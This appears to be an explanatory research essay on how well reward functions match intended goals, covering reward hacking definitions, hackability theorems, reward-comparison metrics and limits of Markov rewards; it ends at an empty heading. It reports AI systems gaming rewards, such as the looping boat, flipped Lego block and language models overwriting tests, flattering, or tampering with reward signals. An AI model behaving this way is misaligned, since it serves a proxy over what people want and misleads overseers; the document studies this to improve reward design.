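# How closely a reward function matches the intended goal, and what determines the match

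## Goals, rewards and losses

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what a learning system does, and training adjusts the system to raise that number. The intended goal is what the designer wants the trained system to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. A reward function can fail to match this goal. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour, gives the example of a household robot whose designer wants a clean house with every object in its place. If the robot were rewarded for reducing visible clutter, it would also earn the reward by pushing things under tables.

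Researchers use "true reward" for a hypothetical reward function that expresses the intended goal exactly, and "proxy reward" for the function that training actually uses. The proxy matches the goal to the extent that both rank the available behaviours in the same order. If the rankings are identical, training can safely maximise the proxy, because any behaviour that earns more reward also serves the goal better. Otherwise, training may find behaviours that earn more reward but serve the goal worse.

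### Policy, reward and return

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. At each step the system is in some situation, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy gives the probability of each possible action in each situation, and learning means changing the policy. The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), bases the approach on the "reward hypothesis", which holds that anything people mean by a goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of rewards over time.

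That sum is the return. Some tasks never end, and an endless sum of rewards can be infinite, so designers usually count later rewards for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones.

The discount factor, γ, is part of how the designer specifies the goal. In an exercise, Sutton and Barto describe a maze robot that earns 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and never gets better at escaping. Every escape has a return of 1, whether it takes ten steps or fifty, so the return does not favour speed. With γ = 0.9, escaping on the tenth step has a return of about 0.39, and escaping on the fiftieth has a return of about 0.006. A reward of −1 for every step in the maze would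 also favour speed, without any discounting.

### How training uses a score

Supervised learning starts from examples labelled with the right answer, such as house records with the sale price. A loss function measures how far the system's predictions are from the labels, and training lowers this loss. For prices, the usual loss is the squared difference between the two. For categories, the natural loss would be the share of wrong answers, but *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that this share is hard to minimise directly. The usual training method, gradient descent, works out how the loss would change if each adjustable number in the network moved slightly, then moves each number in the direction that lowers the loss. Such small moves usually leave the number of wrong answers unchanged, so designers minimise a smoother surrogate instead.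 The real aim is to predict well on new cases, which a low loss on the training examples does not guarantee. *Learning Issues*, a section of another textbook, describes two learners that are both right on every training example, but one treats every case it has not seen as positive and the other treats every such case as negative.

Imitation applies the same method to behaviour. Each example is a situation, its label is what a demonstrator did there, and the loss falls as the policy acts more like the demonstrator. The designer sets the goal by choosing whom to copy, so nobody has to write it down. Large language models begin in much the same way, by learning to predict text that people wrote. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach them skills such as mathematics and programming. A designer can also infer a reward function from demonstrations.

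Reinforcement learning does not use labels. *Learning Issues* distinguishes a loss, which measures closeness to a correct answer, from a reward, which expresses a preference where there is no correct answer. The system tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high total reward. The reward does not show which action would have been better, and it may arrive only after a long series of actions. The policy also determines which situations the system encounters next, so training can lead it into situations very different from any its designers examined. This freedom allowed AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, to find a move so odd that professionals suspected an operator's error. It also allows systems to find ways of earning reward that nobody wanted.

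### From goal to behaviour

A designer turns the intended goal into a reward function, and a learning algorithm turns the reward function into a policy, which determines what the system does. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, name these three stages separately, according to MacSurfer's *Google’s DeepMind asks what it means for AI to fail*. The ideal specification is what the designers have in mind, the design specification is the objective that training optimises, and the revealed specification is how the system actually behaves.

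Designers often have good reasons to reward something other than the goal. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back to the surface. A program can easily detect this, but it happens so rarely that an untrained system rewarded for nothing else would learn nothing. Developers therefore commonly train on the game's score, which also increases when the player kills monsters and collects gold. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring systems in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels to kill monsters instead of going down. Developers can't detect this from a rising score, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises them to log real measures of the task separately from the training reward.

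Overlap belongs to the first link, between the goal and the reward. It measures how similarly the two rank behaviours, regardless of how the system will be trained. It depends on the environment, which determines what behaviours are available. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, researchers trained a system on the game's points, expecting them to reflect progress round the course. The boat instead circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. Dharna and colleagues think that a different layout of targets, or a course with no lagoon, would probably have prevented this even with the same reward.

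The harm done by a poor match between the reward function and the intended goal depends on what the policy learns in training. *Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay based on a 2019 talk, points out that a trained system normally picks each action without access to the reward, which is used only to adjust the policy between actions. So a flaw in the reward does harm only if training arrives at behaviour that exploits it. Even if the reward is faultless, a policy can earn full reward in training and then competently pursue something else in new situations, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The essay calls the match between what people want and the training objective outer alignment, and the match between the training objective and whatever objective the system has learned inner alignment.

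### The flipped Lego block

*Specification gaming*, a DeepMind blog post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), describes a robotics experiment that illustrates both links. The designers wanted the robot to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's underside, measured when the robot was not touching the block. Stacking the block raises its underside and earns reward, but so does turning it upside down. The robot learned to turn the block over, which is much easier than picking it up and placing it.

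The goal here is a relation between two blocks, but the reward measures only the height of the red block's underside. As long as the red block stays upright, the two agree fairly well, because a free block has a high underside only if it is resting on something. Once the block is upside down, the reward is unrelated to the goal. According to Krakovna and colleagues, a fuller reward would require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are simple, but they are easy to forget for anyone picturing blocks the right way up.

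In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated arm 7.5 seconds to pick up one brick and stack it on another. A reward of 1 while the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise fits this goal about as well as a reward can, but the arm learned nothing from it because random movements almost never end in a stack. The researchers therefore added rewards for intermediate steps, including 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for raising it at least three centimetres above the table. The arm flipped the brick because one version of the lifting reward used the wrong reference point on it. This was one of several faults the researchers met while designing the rewards. Their trained policies went on to stack the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

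Another of those faults was that the arm stopped receiving the lifting reward before the stacking reward began, so it would not stack the brick. Discounting alone can cause this. Suppose that holding the brick earns 0.25 per step forever, while putting it in place earns nothing for n steps and then 1 per step forever. Holding has the higher return whenever γⁿ is below 0.25. With γ = 0.9, this happens once the gap reaches 14 steps, or 0.7 seconds in this simulation. With γ = 0.99, the gap would have to reach 138 steps, so changing the discount factor can change the best policy even when the rewards stay the same.

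Popov and colleagues also got the plain stacking reward to work by starting each attempt at a random point along a successful stacking movement, instead of with both bricks on the table. The arm then learned the whole task from 1 million steps of experience, which took less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. The reward matched the goal as closely as before, since only the training had changed.

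Better training can also move a system's behavior further from the intended goal. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm may find an intricate, unintended way to maximize a slightly wrong reward function, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and end up closer to what the designer meant. If so, writing the reward function correctly matters more as algorithms improve.

### What "reward hacking" means

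The flipped block is a common example of reward hacking, a term with several meanings. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance according to the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Hackability is a property of the pair of reward functions, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that a hackable pair may still yield a policy that does well.

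Other papers define hackability differently. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy but optimising it yields less true reward than that policy does. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) requires only that the proxy greatly overestimates the true reward for some action in some situation. That seems too loose, since a system might never take that action.

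People who work with language models also often say "reward hacking" when a model cheats on a task in its prompt, for instance by overwriting the tests that its program should pass. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* calls this task gaming and would keep it separate from the exploitation of a flawed training reward. The two often occur together, because training can reward cheating. But a model can also learn to cheat in other ways, such as from documents about reward hacking, and it can exploit a training reward without cheating, as when it learns to flatter because the reward favours flattery. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) defends the wider usage by arguing that both cases have the same structure, since the prompt captures only part of what the user wants and the model optimises for the prompt.

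The remaining use concerns systems that pursue the reward signal for its own sake, if necessary by tampering with the mechanism that produces it. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Alex Turner traces the confusion between this behavior and the gaming of a badly specified task to a 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues that covered both. Turner saw almost only gaming in the models of 2025.

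Reward hacking here means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that serves the intended goal poorly. Training or selection must be increasing a reward, so cheating on a prompt counts only if such a reward favoured it. The definition applies whatever the system's motives, and it covers both faults in the reward itself and simulator bugs that let the system collect a sensible reward without doing the task. Dharna and colleagues treat these two kinds of fault as overlapping categories, and acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy because reward and environment define the task together.

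Tasks differ a great deal in how much room they leave for a mismatch between reward and goal. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts picking out the image tiles that contain a traffic light, which a designer can describe precisely, with the many tasks whose nuances are hard to express mathematically. This raises the question of which properties of a task make a reward written for it track the intended goal. The Lego arm raises a second question, because it learned nothing from a reward under one training scheme and learned the whole task from the same reward under another. That question is which properties of a learning algorithm make the behaviour it produces from a given reward track the goal.

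## Measuring the overlap

Explaining why some rewards track their goals better than others requires a way to measure overlap. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows why comparing the numbers directly does not work. Multiplying every reward by a thousand makes the numbers very different but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A reward function made of tiny numbers is numerically close to its own negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order.

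Designers often check a reward function by training a system on it and watching what the system does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that this can mislead. A good reward can appear bad because the training failed, as it first did with the Lego arm. A bad reward can also appear good. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The system will go for A, as the user wants, but if A later becomes unreachable, it will go for C, the outcome the user likes least.

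Researchers have therefore developed measures that compare how two reward functions rank behaviours, without training anything.

### Return as a dot product

Most of these measures use the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less. For situation s and action a, it is

η(s, a) = P₀(s, a) + γP₁(s, a) + γ²P₂(s, a) + …

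where Pₜ(s, a) is the probability that the policy is in s and takes a at step t. Multiplying each entry by the reward for that situation and action, and adding up the results, gives the expected return:

J = Σ η(s, a) R(s, a)

This is the dot product of two lists of numbers, one for the policy and one for the reward.

In the brick-stacking example with γ = 0.9, a policy that holds the brick forever has an occupancy of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for holding, so with a reward of 0.25 per step its return is 2.5. A policy that takes 14 unrewarded steps to move the brick and then leaves it stacked has an occupancy of about 7.7 for moving and 2.3 for stacked, so with a reward of 1 per stacked step its return is about 2.3. The occupancies add up to 10 for both policies. Some papers multiply them by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1.

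*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies optimisation using a geometric picture based on the dot product. Each policy is a point, and the points for all policies fill a solid shape with flat faces. Its corners are deterministic policies, which never choose at random. A reward function is an arrow, and a policy's return depends on how far the policy lies in the arrow's direction. Policies with equal returns lie on a flat slice at right angles to the arrow.

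Different reward functions can rank all policies identically. According to a theorem that Skalse and colleagues use in *STARC*, this happens exactly when one function can be turned into the other by three kinds of change:

- **Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- **Potential shaping** adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ gives each situation a number. The charge for leaving a situation cancels the bonus for arriving there, so over an endless run only −Φ of the starting situation remains. All policies start from the same distribution of situations, so every expected return shifts by the same amount.
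- **Redistribution over next states** changes how the reward depends on where an action leads, while keeping the action's average reward the same. Paying 1 for a coin toss is equivalent to paying 2 for heads and nothing for tails.

Two reward functions that differ only in these ways are equivalent, so a proxy can match the true reward perfectly without assigning the same numbers.

### Hackability and the cleaning robot

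Hackability is the strictest of the measures. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

One such reversal is enough. A tie on either side does not count.

The preprint of *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the definition, illustrates it with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A plan marks each room 1 if the robot cleans it and 0 if not, so there are eight plans. A plan's total reward is its dot product with the list of room rewards, and the plan serves as the occupancy measure.

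Suppose the true reward is [1, 1, 1] but the designer forgets the kitchen and uses the proxy [1, 1, 0]. This pair is unhackable over the eight plans. A plan that scores higher than another on the proxy must clean at least one more room out of the attic and bedroom. Even if it skips the kitchen and the other plan doesn't, it loses only 1, so its true reward is at least as high. If the designer also forgets the bedroom, the proxy becomes [1, 0, 0], which is hackable. On this proxy, cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, but their true rewards are 1 and 2.

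A designer might instead ignore differences in importance and count rooms, using the proxy [1, 1, 1]. If the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], the pair is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. The pair becomes hackable if the true reward is [1, 1.5, 3], because cleaning the attic and bedroom then scores higher than cleaning only the kitchen on the proxy (2 versus 1) but lower on the true reward (2.5 versus 3).

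Skalse and colleagues suggest as a rough guide that a proxy can leave out details if together they matter less than any single thing it includes. They found no simple rule that settles every case, even for this robot, so a designer has to check that no two sets of rooms produce a reversal.

### What happens when plans can be random

Leaving the kitchen out of the proxy is harmless only because the robot cleans each room either always or never. If it can also clean a room with some probability, a worse plan can score higher on the proxy. For example, let (0.5, 0.5, 0) be the plan that cleans the attic half the time, the bedroom half the time and the kitchen never. This plan beats (0.4, 0.4, 1) by 1.0 to 0.8 on the proxy [1, 1, 0], but loses by 1.0 to 1.8 on the true reward [1, 1, 1]. With yes-or-no plans, any gain on the proxy was at least one whole room, which was enough to make up for not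 cleaning the kitchen. With random plans, the gain can be arbitrarily small even when the robot stops cleaning the kitchen entirely.

The same thing happens in every environment with finitely many situations and actions. A policy that gives every action some probability can change slightly in any direction. For each reward function, a flat slice of equally good policies runs through this policy, with better policies on one side and worse ones on the other. If the slices for two reward functions cross, some nearby policies are better under one reward and worse under the other, so the pair is hackable. If the slices coincide but their better sides are opposite, every improvement on one reward is a loss on the other.

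Two possibilities remain. Either the slices coincide and the arrows point the same way, which makes the rewards equivalent, or at least one reward is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent or at least one is trivial.

Considering only good policies does not avoid the theorem, which covers any set that contains some policy together with all slight variations of it. The set of policies that come close to the highest proxy return is such a set, and so is the set of nearly deterministic policies. For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, as long as the policies do not all have the same occupancy measure. To find this partner, they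 gradually rotate the reward vector towards its opposite and stop when two policies that used to differ in return first become tied, before any pair has changed places. In a later summary with almost the same title, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse says this result is unlikely to be much use in practice, because the partner is essentially a slightly altered copy of the original reward.

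Several papers state the theorem too loosely. The abstract of Skalse and colleagues says that two rewards can be unhackable over all stochastic policies only if "one of them is constant". This leaves out equivalent pairs, and a trivial reward need not be constant either, since a reward made up only of potential shaping gives every policy the same return. Karwowski and colleagues describe the result as showing that no non-trivial proxy can be guaranteed unhackable, whatever the true reward. But the true reward and anything equivalent to it would be such proxies. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) says that the proxy has to be a multiple of the true reward, which leaves out shaping and redistribution. The last two mistakes make the condition sound even harder to meet than it is.

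### Is hackability too strict?

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "cannot be safely optimized". They also argue that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to people's broader values. Laidlaw and colleagues object that practically every realistic proxy is hackable in this sense, so hackability cannot separate good proxies from bad ones.

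The random cleaning plans support this objection. The plan (0.5, 0.5, 0) beats (0.4, 0.4, 1) on the proxy, but a robot that starts from the second plan could earn more proxy reward by cleaning the attic and bedroom more often while still cleaning the kitchen. Skipping the kitchen would raise the proxy reward only if it freed time for the other rooms, and in this example it does not. Training on this proxy would therefore not drive the robot towards the reversal.

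Skalse and colleagues call their definition "strict, arguably too strict". Their main worry is its symmetry. A pair of reward functions counts as hackable even if the only reversals involve some complicated behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward, which training on the proxy would hardly ever find. For example, they remark that a system learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Simple behaviours with low proxy reward and high true reward are more worrying, because a system may adopt them early in training and lead its designers to trust the proxy before further training lowers the true reward.

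The paper suggests two ways to relax the definition. One is to ignore reversals that lower the true reward by less than a fixed amount. The other is to count the policies the proxy puts in the wrong order, weighted by how likely training is to encounter them. Either would replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of degree.

### The angle between two rewards

The geometric picture already contains a measure of degree, the angle between the two arrows:

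cos θ = (R₁ · R₂) / (|R₁| |R₂|)

An angle of 0° means that the rewards agree completely, and 180° means that they are opposites. For the forgotten kitchen, with true reward [1, 1, 1] and proxy [1, 1, 0], the cosine is 2/(√3 × √2), or about 0.82, and the angle is about 35°. For the room count, with true reward [1, 1.5, 3] and proxy [1, 1, 1], the cosine is about 0.91 and the angle about 25°. Over the eight plans, only the room count is hackable, even though its angle is smaller. This is possible because the angle takes all directions into account at once, while hackability depends on whether the two rewards rank any single pair of plans in opposite order.

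In longer tasks, part of each arrow, such as the part added by shaping, doesn't affect the ranking of policies. Karwowski and colleagues therefore project the arrows onto the space that policies can occupy before measuring the angle between them. This projected angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. So over all stochastic policies, any two non-trivial rewards with an angle above zero are hackable, and the angle measures how far apart they are.

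The projected angle belongs to a family of measures that Skalse and colleagues call STARC metrics, short for standardised reward comparison. Computing one takes three steps:

1. Replace each reward function with a standard version, which is the same for all functions that differ only by shaping and redistribution.
2. Divide by the function's size, so that scale does not matter.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

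One way to do the first step is to choose any policy π and compute V(s), its expected return from each situation s. The standard reward for an action in s is then its average immediate reward, plus the average of γV(s′) over the situations s′ it may lead to, minus V(s). This is how much better or worse it is to take that action once and then follow π than to follow π from the start.

These distances bound regret, which is the true reward lost by choosing one policy over another when the chosen policy scores at least as high under the proxy. Skalse and colleagues prove that the largest possible regret, as a share of the gap between the best and worst true returns, lies between two positive constant multiples of the distance. This worst case is therefore small if and only if the distance is small.

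The constants are loose enough that a pair of reward functions with a smaller angle can have a slightly larger worst-case loss, as the cleaning robot shows. When the proxy leaves out the kitchen, cleaning only the attic and bedroom scores the same as cleaning all three rooms, but is worth 2 instead of 3. The possible loss is 1 out of a full range of 3, or 33%. When the proxy counts rooms, cleaning only the attic scores the same as cleaning only the kitchen, but is worth 1 instead of 3. The possible loss is 2 out of a full range of 5.5, or 36%, even though this pair has the smaller angle.

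STARC's forerunner is EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), by Gleave and colleagues. It removes potential shaping from both rewards, then computes the correlation ρ between them over a chosen spread of situations, actions and next situations, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for perfect disagreement. This distance is a pseudometric. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that two different functions can therefore be at distance zero, which is useful when they lead to the same best policies.

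Gleave and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, but only for policies that are optimal for one reward or the other. Skalse and colleagues extend the bound to all pairs of policies, but criticise it because it scales with the size of the true reward function's values, which can be very large even when the best and worst policies have similar returns. EPIC gives no bound relative to the gap between those returns.

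Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 situations and 4 actions. EPIC's distance had a correlation of 0.778 with actual regret, and a comparable STARC metric reached 0.856. Estimates are rougher in continuous environments. For a simulated robot arm reaching for a target, a STARC metric ranked four alternative rewards in the expected order, but it put a shaped copy of the true reward at a distance of about 0.9 when the correct distance was 0. The researchers attribute this to sampling noise, which always adds to the estimate. Such estimates can therefore be used to rank proxies, but not to tell whether the best one is close to the true reward.

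### Correlation under ordinary behaviour

The angle takes every possible policy into account, including many that no designer would think of. Laidlaw and colleagues instead start from how people choose proxies. They argue that a designer usually imagines some ordinary range of behaviour and picks a reward that reflects the goal within it. They call the policy that produces this behaviour the base policy. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces.

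Their main example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The base policy follows a common model of human driving, under which higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes. But a policy that maximises average speed blocks the slip roads, so motorway traffic flows freely while the cars waiting to join it stand still. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a slip road indefinitely, so this behaviour has almost no effect on the correlation under the base policy. Average speed is hackable by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition because the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy.

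The definition excludes reward functions that nobody would propose as proxies, such as the negative of the true reward. It also allows the proxy to be very wrong about situations that the base policy never reaches. Earlier work on robust training assumed that the proxy and the true reward never differ by more than a fixed amount, but Laidlaw and colleagues found that many realistic proxies exceed this limit. Their definition also suits rewards learned from human judgements. If people judge the outputs of some policy, and the learned reward predicts their judgements well on similar outputs, it will correlate with the true reward under that policy.

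For the cleaning robot, each plan can count as a single action. If the base policy picks each of the eight plans equally often, the correlation between proxy and true totals equals the cosine of the angle, because whether each room gets cleaned then varies independently and by the same amount. The correlation is 0.82 for the forgotten-kitchen proxy and 0.91 for the room-count proxy. Another base policy can give a very different correlation for the same two reward functions. If the robot always cleans either the attic and bedroom or only the kitchen, the room count is higher exactly when the true reward is lower, so the correlation is −1.

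Unlike EPIC and STARC, this correlation does not remove shaping. A proxy can therefore rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and still correlate poorly with it, because it rewards progress at different moments.

### Agreement with a person's ranking

All these measures need the true reward function, which is usually what the designer lacks. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use a person's preferences instead. The person ranks some trajectories, which are records of what a system did from start to finish, and the researchers check whether the reward function ranks them in the same order. Their trajectory alignment coefficient is an established statistic for comparing rankings, Kendall's tau-b:

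σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In one example, a self-driving car can complete its journey for a return of 10, stay parked for 0, or crash for −50. A fourth option is a gamble that completes the journey nine times out of ten and crashes otherwise, with an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward function matches people's preferences on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

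Without the gamble, the coefficient would be 1. The reward function puts the three certain outcomes in the right order but understates how much worse a crash is than staying parked. A return below −90 for crashing would correct this. The gamble reveals the error because a ranking of outcomes that are certain contains little information about how far apart they are. Random plans exposed the forgotten kitchen in a similar way.

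If a person ranked the cleaning robot's eight plans by the true reward in each example, the proxy that omits the kitchen would score 0.76. It puts no pair of plans in the opposite order, but ten pairs are tied in only one of the two rankings. The proxy that counts rooms would score 0.81, with one pair in the opposite order and six tied in only one ranking. Like the angle and the correlation, the coefficient gives the better score to the room count, which is the hackable proxy.

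Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, using a small grid world in which a simulated creature looks for food and water and tries to spend as little time hungry as possible. Participants compared two reward functions at a time. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% when they also saw the coefficient. The preferences came from the task's own scoring rule, so the study did not test what happens when an expert's ranking is inconsistent or mistaken.

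Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) came closer to real reward design in a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked another 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags. One of the researchers had supplied the preferences by comparing 148 pairs of video clips by hand. Every participant could see the returns their weights gave to both clips in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient. Systems trained on the rewards of those six landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, against 20% for the other five. The groups were very small and results varied widely within them, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

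The same team then trained reward models to maximise a smoothed version of the coefficient. They prove that, with error-free preferences and as the smoothing approaches zero, the best models are exactly those that agree with every comparison in the data. All of these models score 1, even if they disagree completely about behaviour that nobody compared.

### Which behaviours to compare

The measures differ in what a designer must know to use them and in what they leave out.

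| Measure | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hackability | Both reward functions and a set of policies | How large a reversal is, and how likely training is to reach it |
| Angle (STARC) | Both reward functions and samples of what actions lead to in the environment | Which behaviours the rewards disagree about |
| Correlation | Both rewards for the steps that a base policy takes | Behaviour that is rare under the base policy |
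| Trajectory alignment coefficient | A person's ranking of sample behaviours | Behaviour outside the sample |

All of these measures give an overlap relative to some set of behaviours. The reward that omits the kitchen is unhackable over eight plans but hackable once plans can be random. The room count's correlation with the intended goal is 0.91 or −1, depending on what the robot usually does. Even the angle covers only the policies possible in one environment, though it covers all of those.

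Reward functions designed by people also fit some behaviours better than others. *Evaluating the Alignment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, a student research poster by Khandoker, Muslimani and Taylor, examined rewards that people had designed for the same food-and-water task. Only 5% of the rewards were misaligned in comparisons of high-performing trajectories, but 78% were misaligned in comparisons of low-performing ones. A designer who checked such a reward only against good behaviour would usually find nothing wrong with it. But an untrained system mostly behaves badly, so training would begin where the reward is least reliable.

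Researchers disagree about how wide the set of behaviours should be. Gleave and colleagues recommend a broad one, and EPIC includes steps that are impossible in the training environment because they might become possible where the system is deployed. According to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), this is a problem for learned rewards, which give inaccurate values for steps unlike those in their training data. That paper's measure, like STARC, uses the environment's actual dynamics, so its result may not hold in an environment with different dynamics. Skalse and colleagues answer that a designer can compute the distance using the new environment, but this requires knowing what that environment will be.

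The behaviours of the fully trained system would be the most useful ones to compare when predicting the outcome of training. The regret bound of Gleave and colleagues is tightest when the coverage distribution resembles the behaviour of the optimal policies, but those policies are often too hard to find, which was one reason to measure rewards directly. Muslimani and colleagues compromise by partly training systems on several different reward functions and asking people to rank what they do. In the food-and-water task, scores based on 12 such trajectories closely tracked scores based on 1,200. Using the smaller sample saves the person ranking them a great deal of work, but a flaw that only a fully trained system would exploit may not appear in either sample.

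## Writing a goal as a reward: what can be expressed and what gets left out

Measuring the overlap between a proxy and a true reward assumes that a true reward exists. The reward hypothesis implies that one exists for every goal. Whether this is right depends on what counts as a goal and what the reward can be based on. Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation, the action and the next situation.

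### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three forms that a designer's task might take:

- a set of acceptable policies, with every other policy unacceptable
- an ordering of policies from better to worse, which may leave some pairs unranked
- an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, such as one that puts reaching the goal safely within thirty steps above merely getting to a halfway point

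A reward function expresses the task if the returns follow the same pattern as the task. If the task is a set of acceptable policies, for example, those policies must all share the highest return, and every other policy must have a lower one. Abel and colleagues proved that each form of task includes some that no Markov reward can express in some environments. One such task is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

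To see why in a smaller task, suppose a system passes through two situations in order and can go left or right in each. The designer accepts "left, then right" and "right, then left", but not the same choice twice. A Markov reward gives each choice a fixed value, x_L or x_R in the first situation and y_L or y_R in the second. The acceptable policies have returns of x_L + y_R and x_R + y_L, and the unacceptable ones have returns of x_L + y_L and x_R + y_R. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones.

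The designer can solve this problem by adding a record of the first choice to the description of the second situation. The designer can then reward a different choice. But the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, so a reward that depends on everything that has happened is hard to learn from.

Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that either find a suitable reward for a task or show that none exists. They applied one to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed as a reward, and the expressible share fell as the policies in a set became less alike. Designers do not choose goals at random, so this experiment does not measure how often real goals are inexpressible.

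### When a reward is enough

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identified conditions a goal must meet for a Markov reward to express it. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, and assume that the designer judges policies only by the histories they produce. Four of their conditions come from the standard theory of rational choice. The designer must be able to compare any two gambles, and her preferences must not be circular. Independence requires that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C. Continuity requires that if she ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

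These four conditions guarantee a number u(h) for the value of each whole history h. A designer could then reward each step by how much it changes this number, but that reward might depend on the entire past. The fifth condition removes this dependence. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. The value of a history then breaks up into separate rewards:

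u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward and discount exist exactly when the preferences meet all five conditions. In the left-right task, the designer prefers right to left after the agent goes left, and left to right after it goes right. This reversal breaks the fifth condition, because a factor that is never negative can weaken a preference but cannot reverse it.

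Goals with a limit can break independence. Suppose a taxi operator wants as much income as possible while keeping average energy use to 10 units a day. Plan A earns 1 and uses 10, and plan B earns 3 and uses 12. The operator prefers A because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the taxi stays parked, earning and using nothing. Plan A then averages 0.5 in income and 5 in energy, and plan B averages 1.5 and 6. Both are within the limit, so the operator prefers B. No sum of rewards produces this reversal. The designer could instead subtract a penalty for energy use from the reward, but that is a different goal, because enough income could then justify any amount of energy.

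A dislike of risk can also be hard to write as a reward. If the operator wants steady income, the best choice in the afternoon may depend on how much the taxi earned in the morning. Adding the morning's takings to the description of the situation solves this, as a similar addition did for the left-right task.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable reward exists for any goal that meets the conditions, but the designer still has to find it. If the goal is to reach a square on a grid as quickly as possible, a reward of −1 per step works, as it does for the maze robot. Knox shows in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that a similar-looking reward of 1 for every step towards the square is misaligned, because a system can earn more by stepping away and back again forever than by arriving.

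### What happens to the things a reward omits

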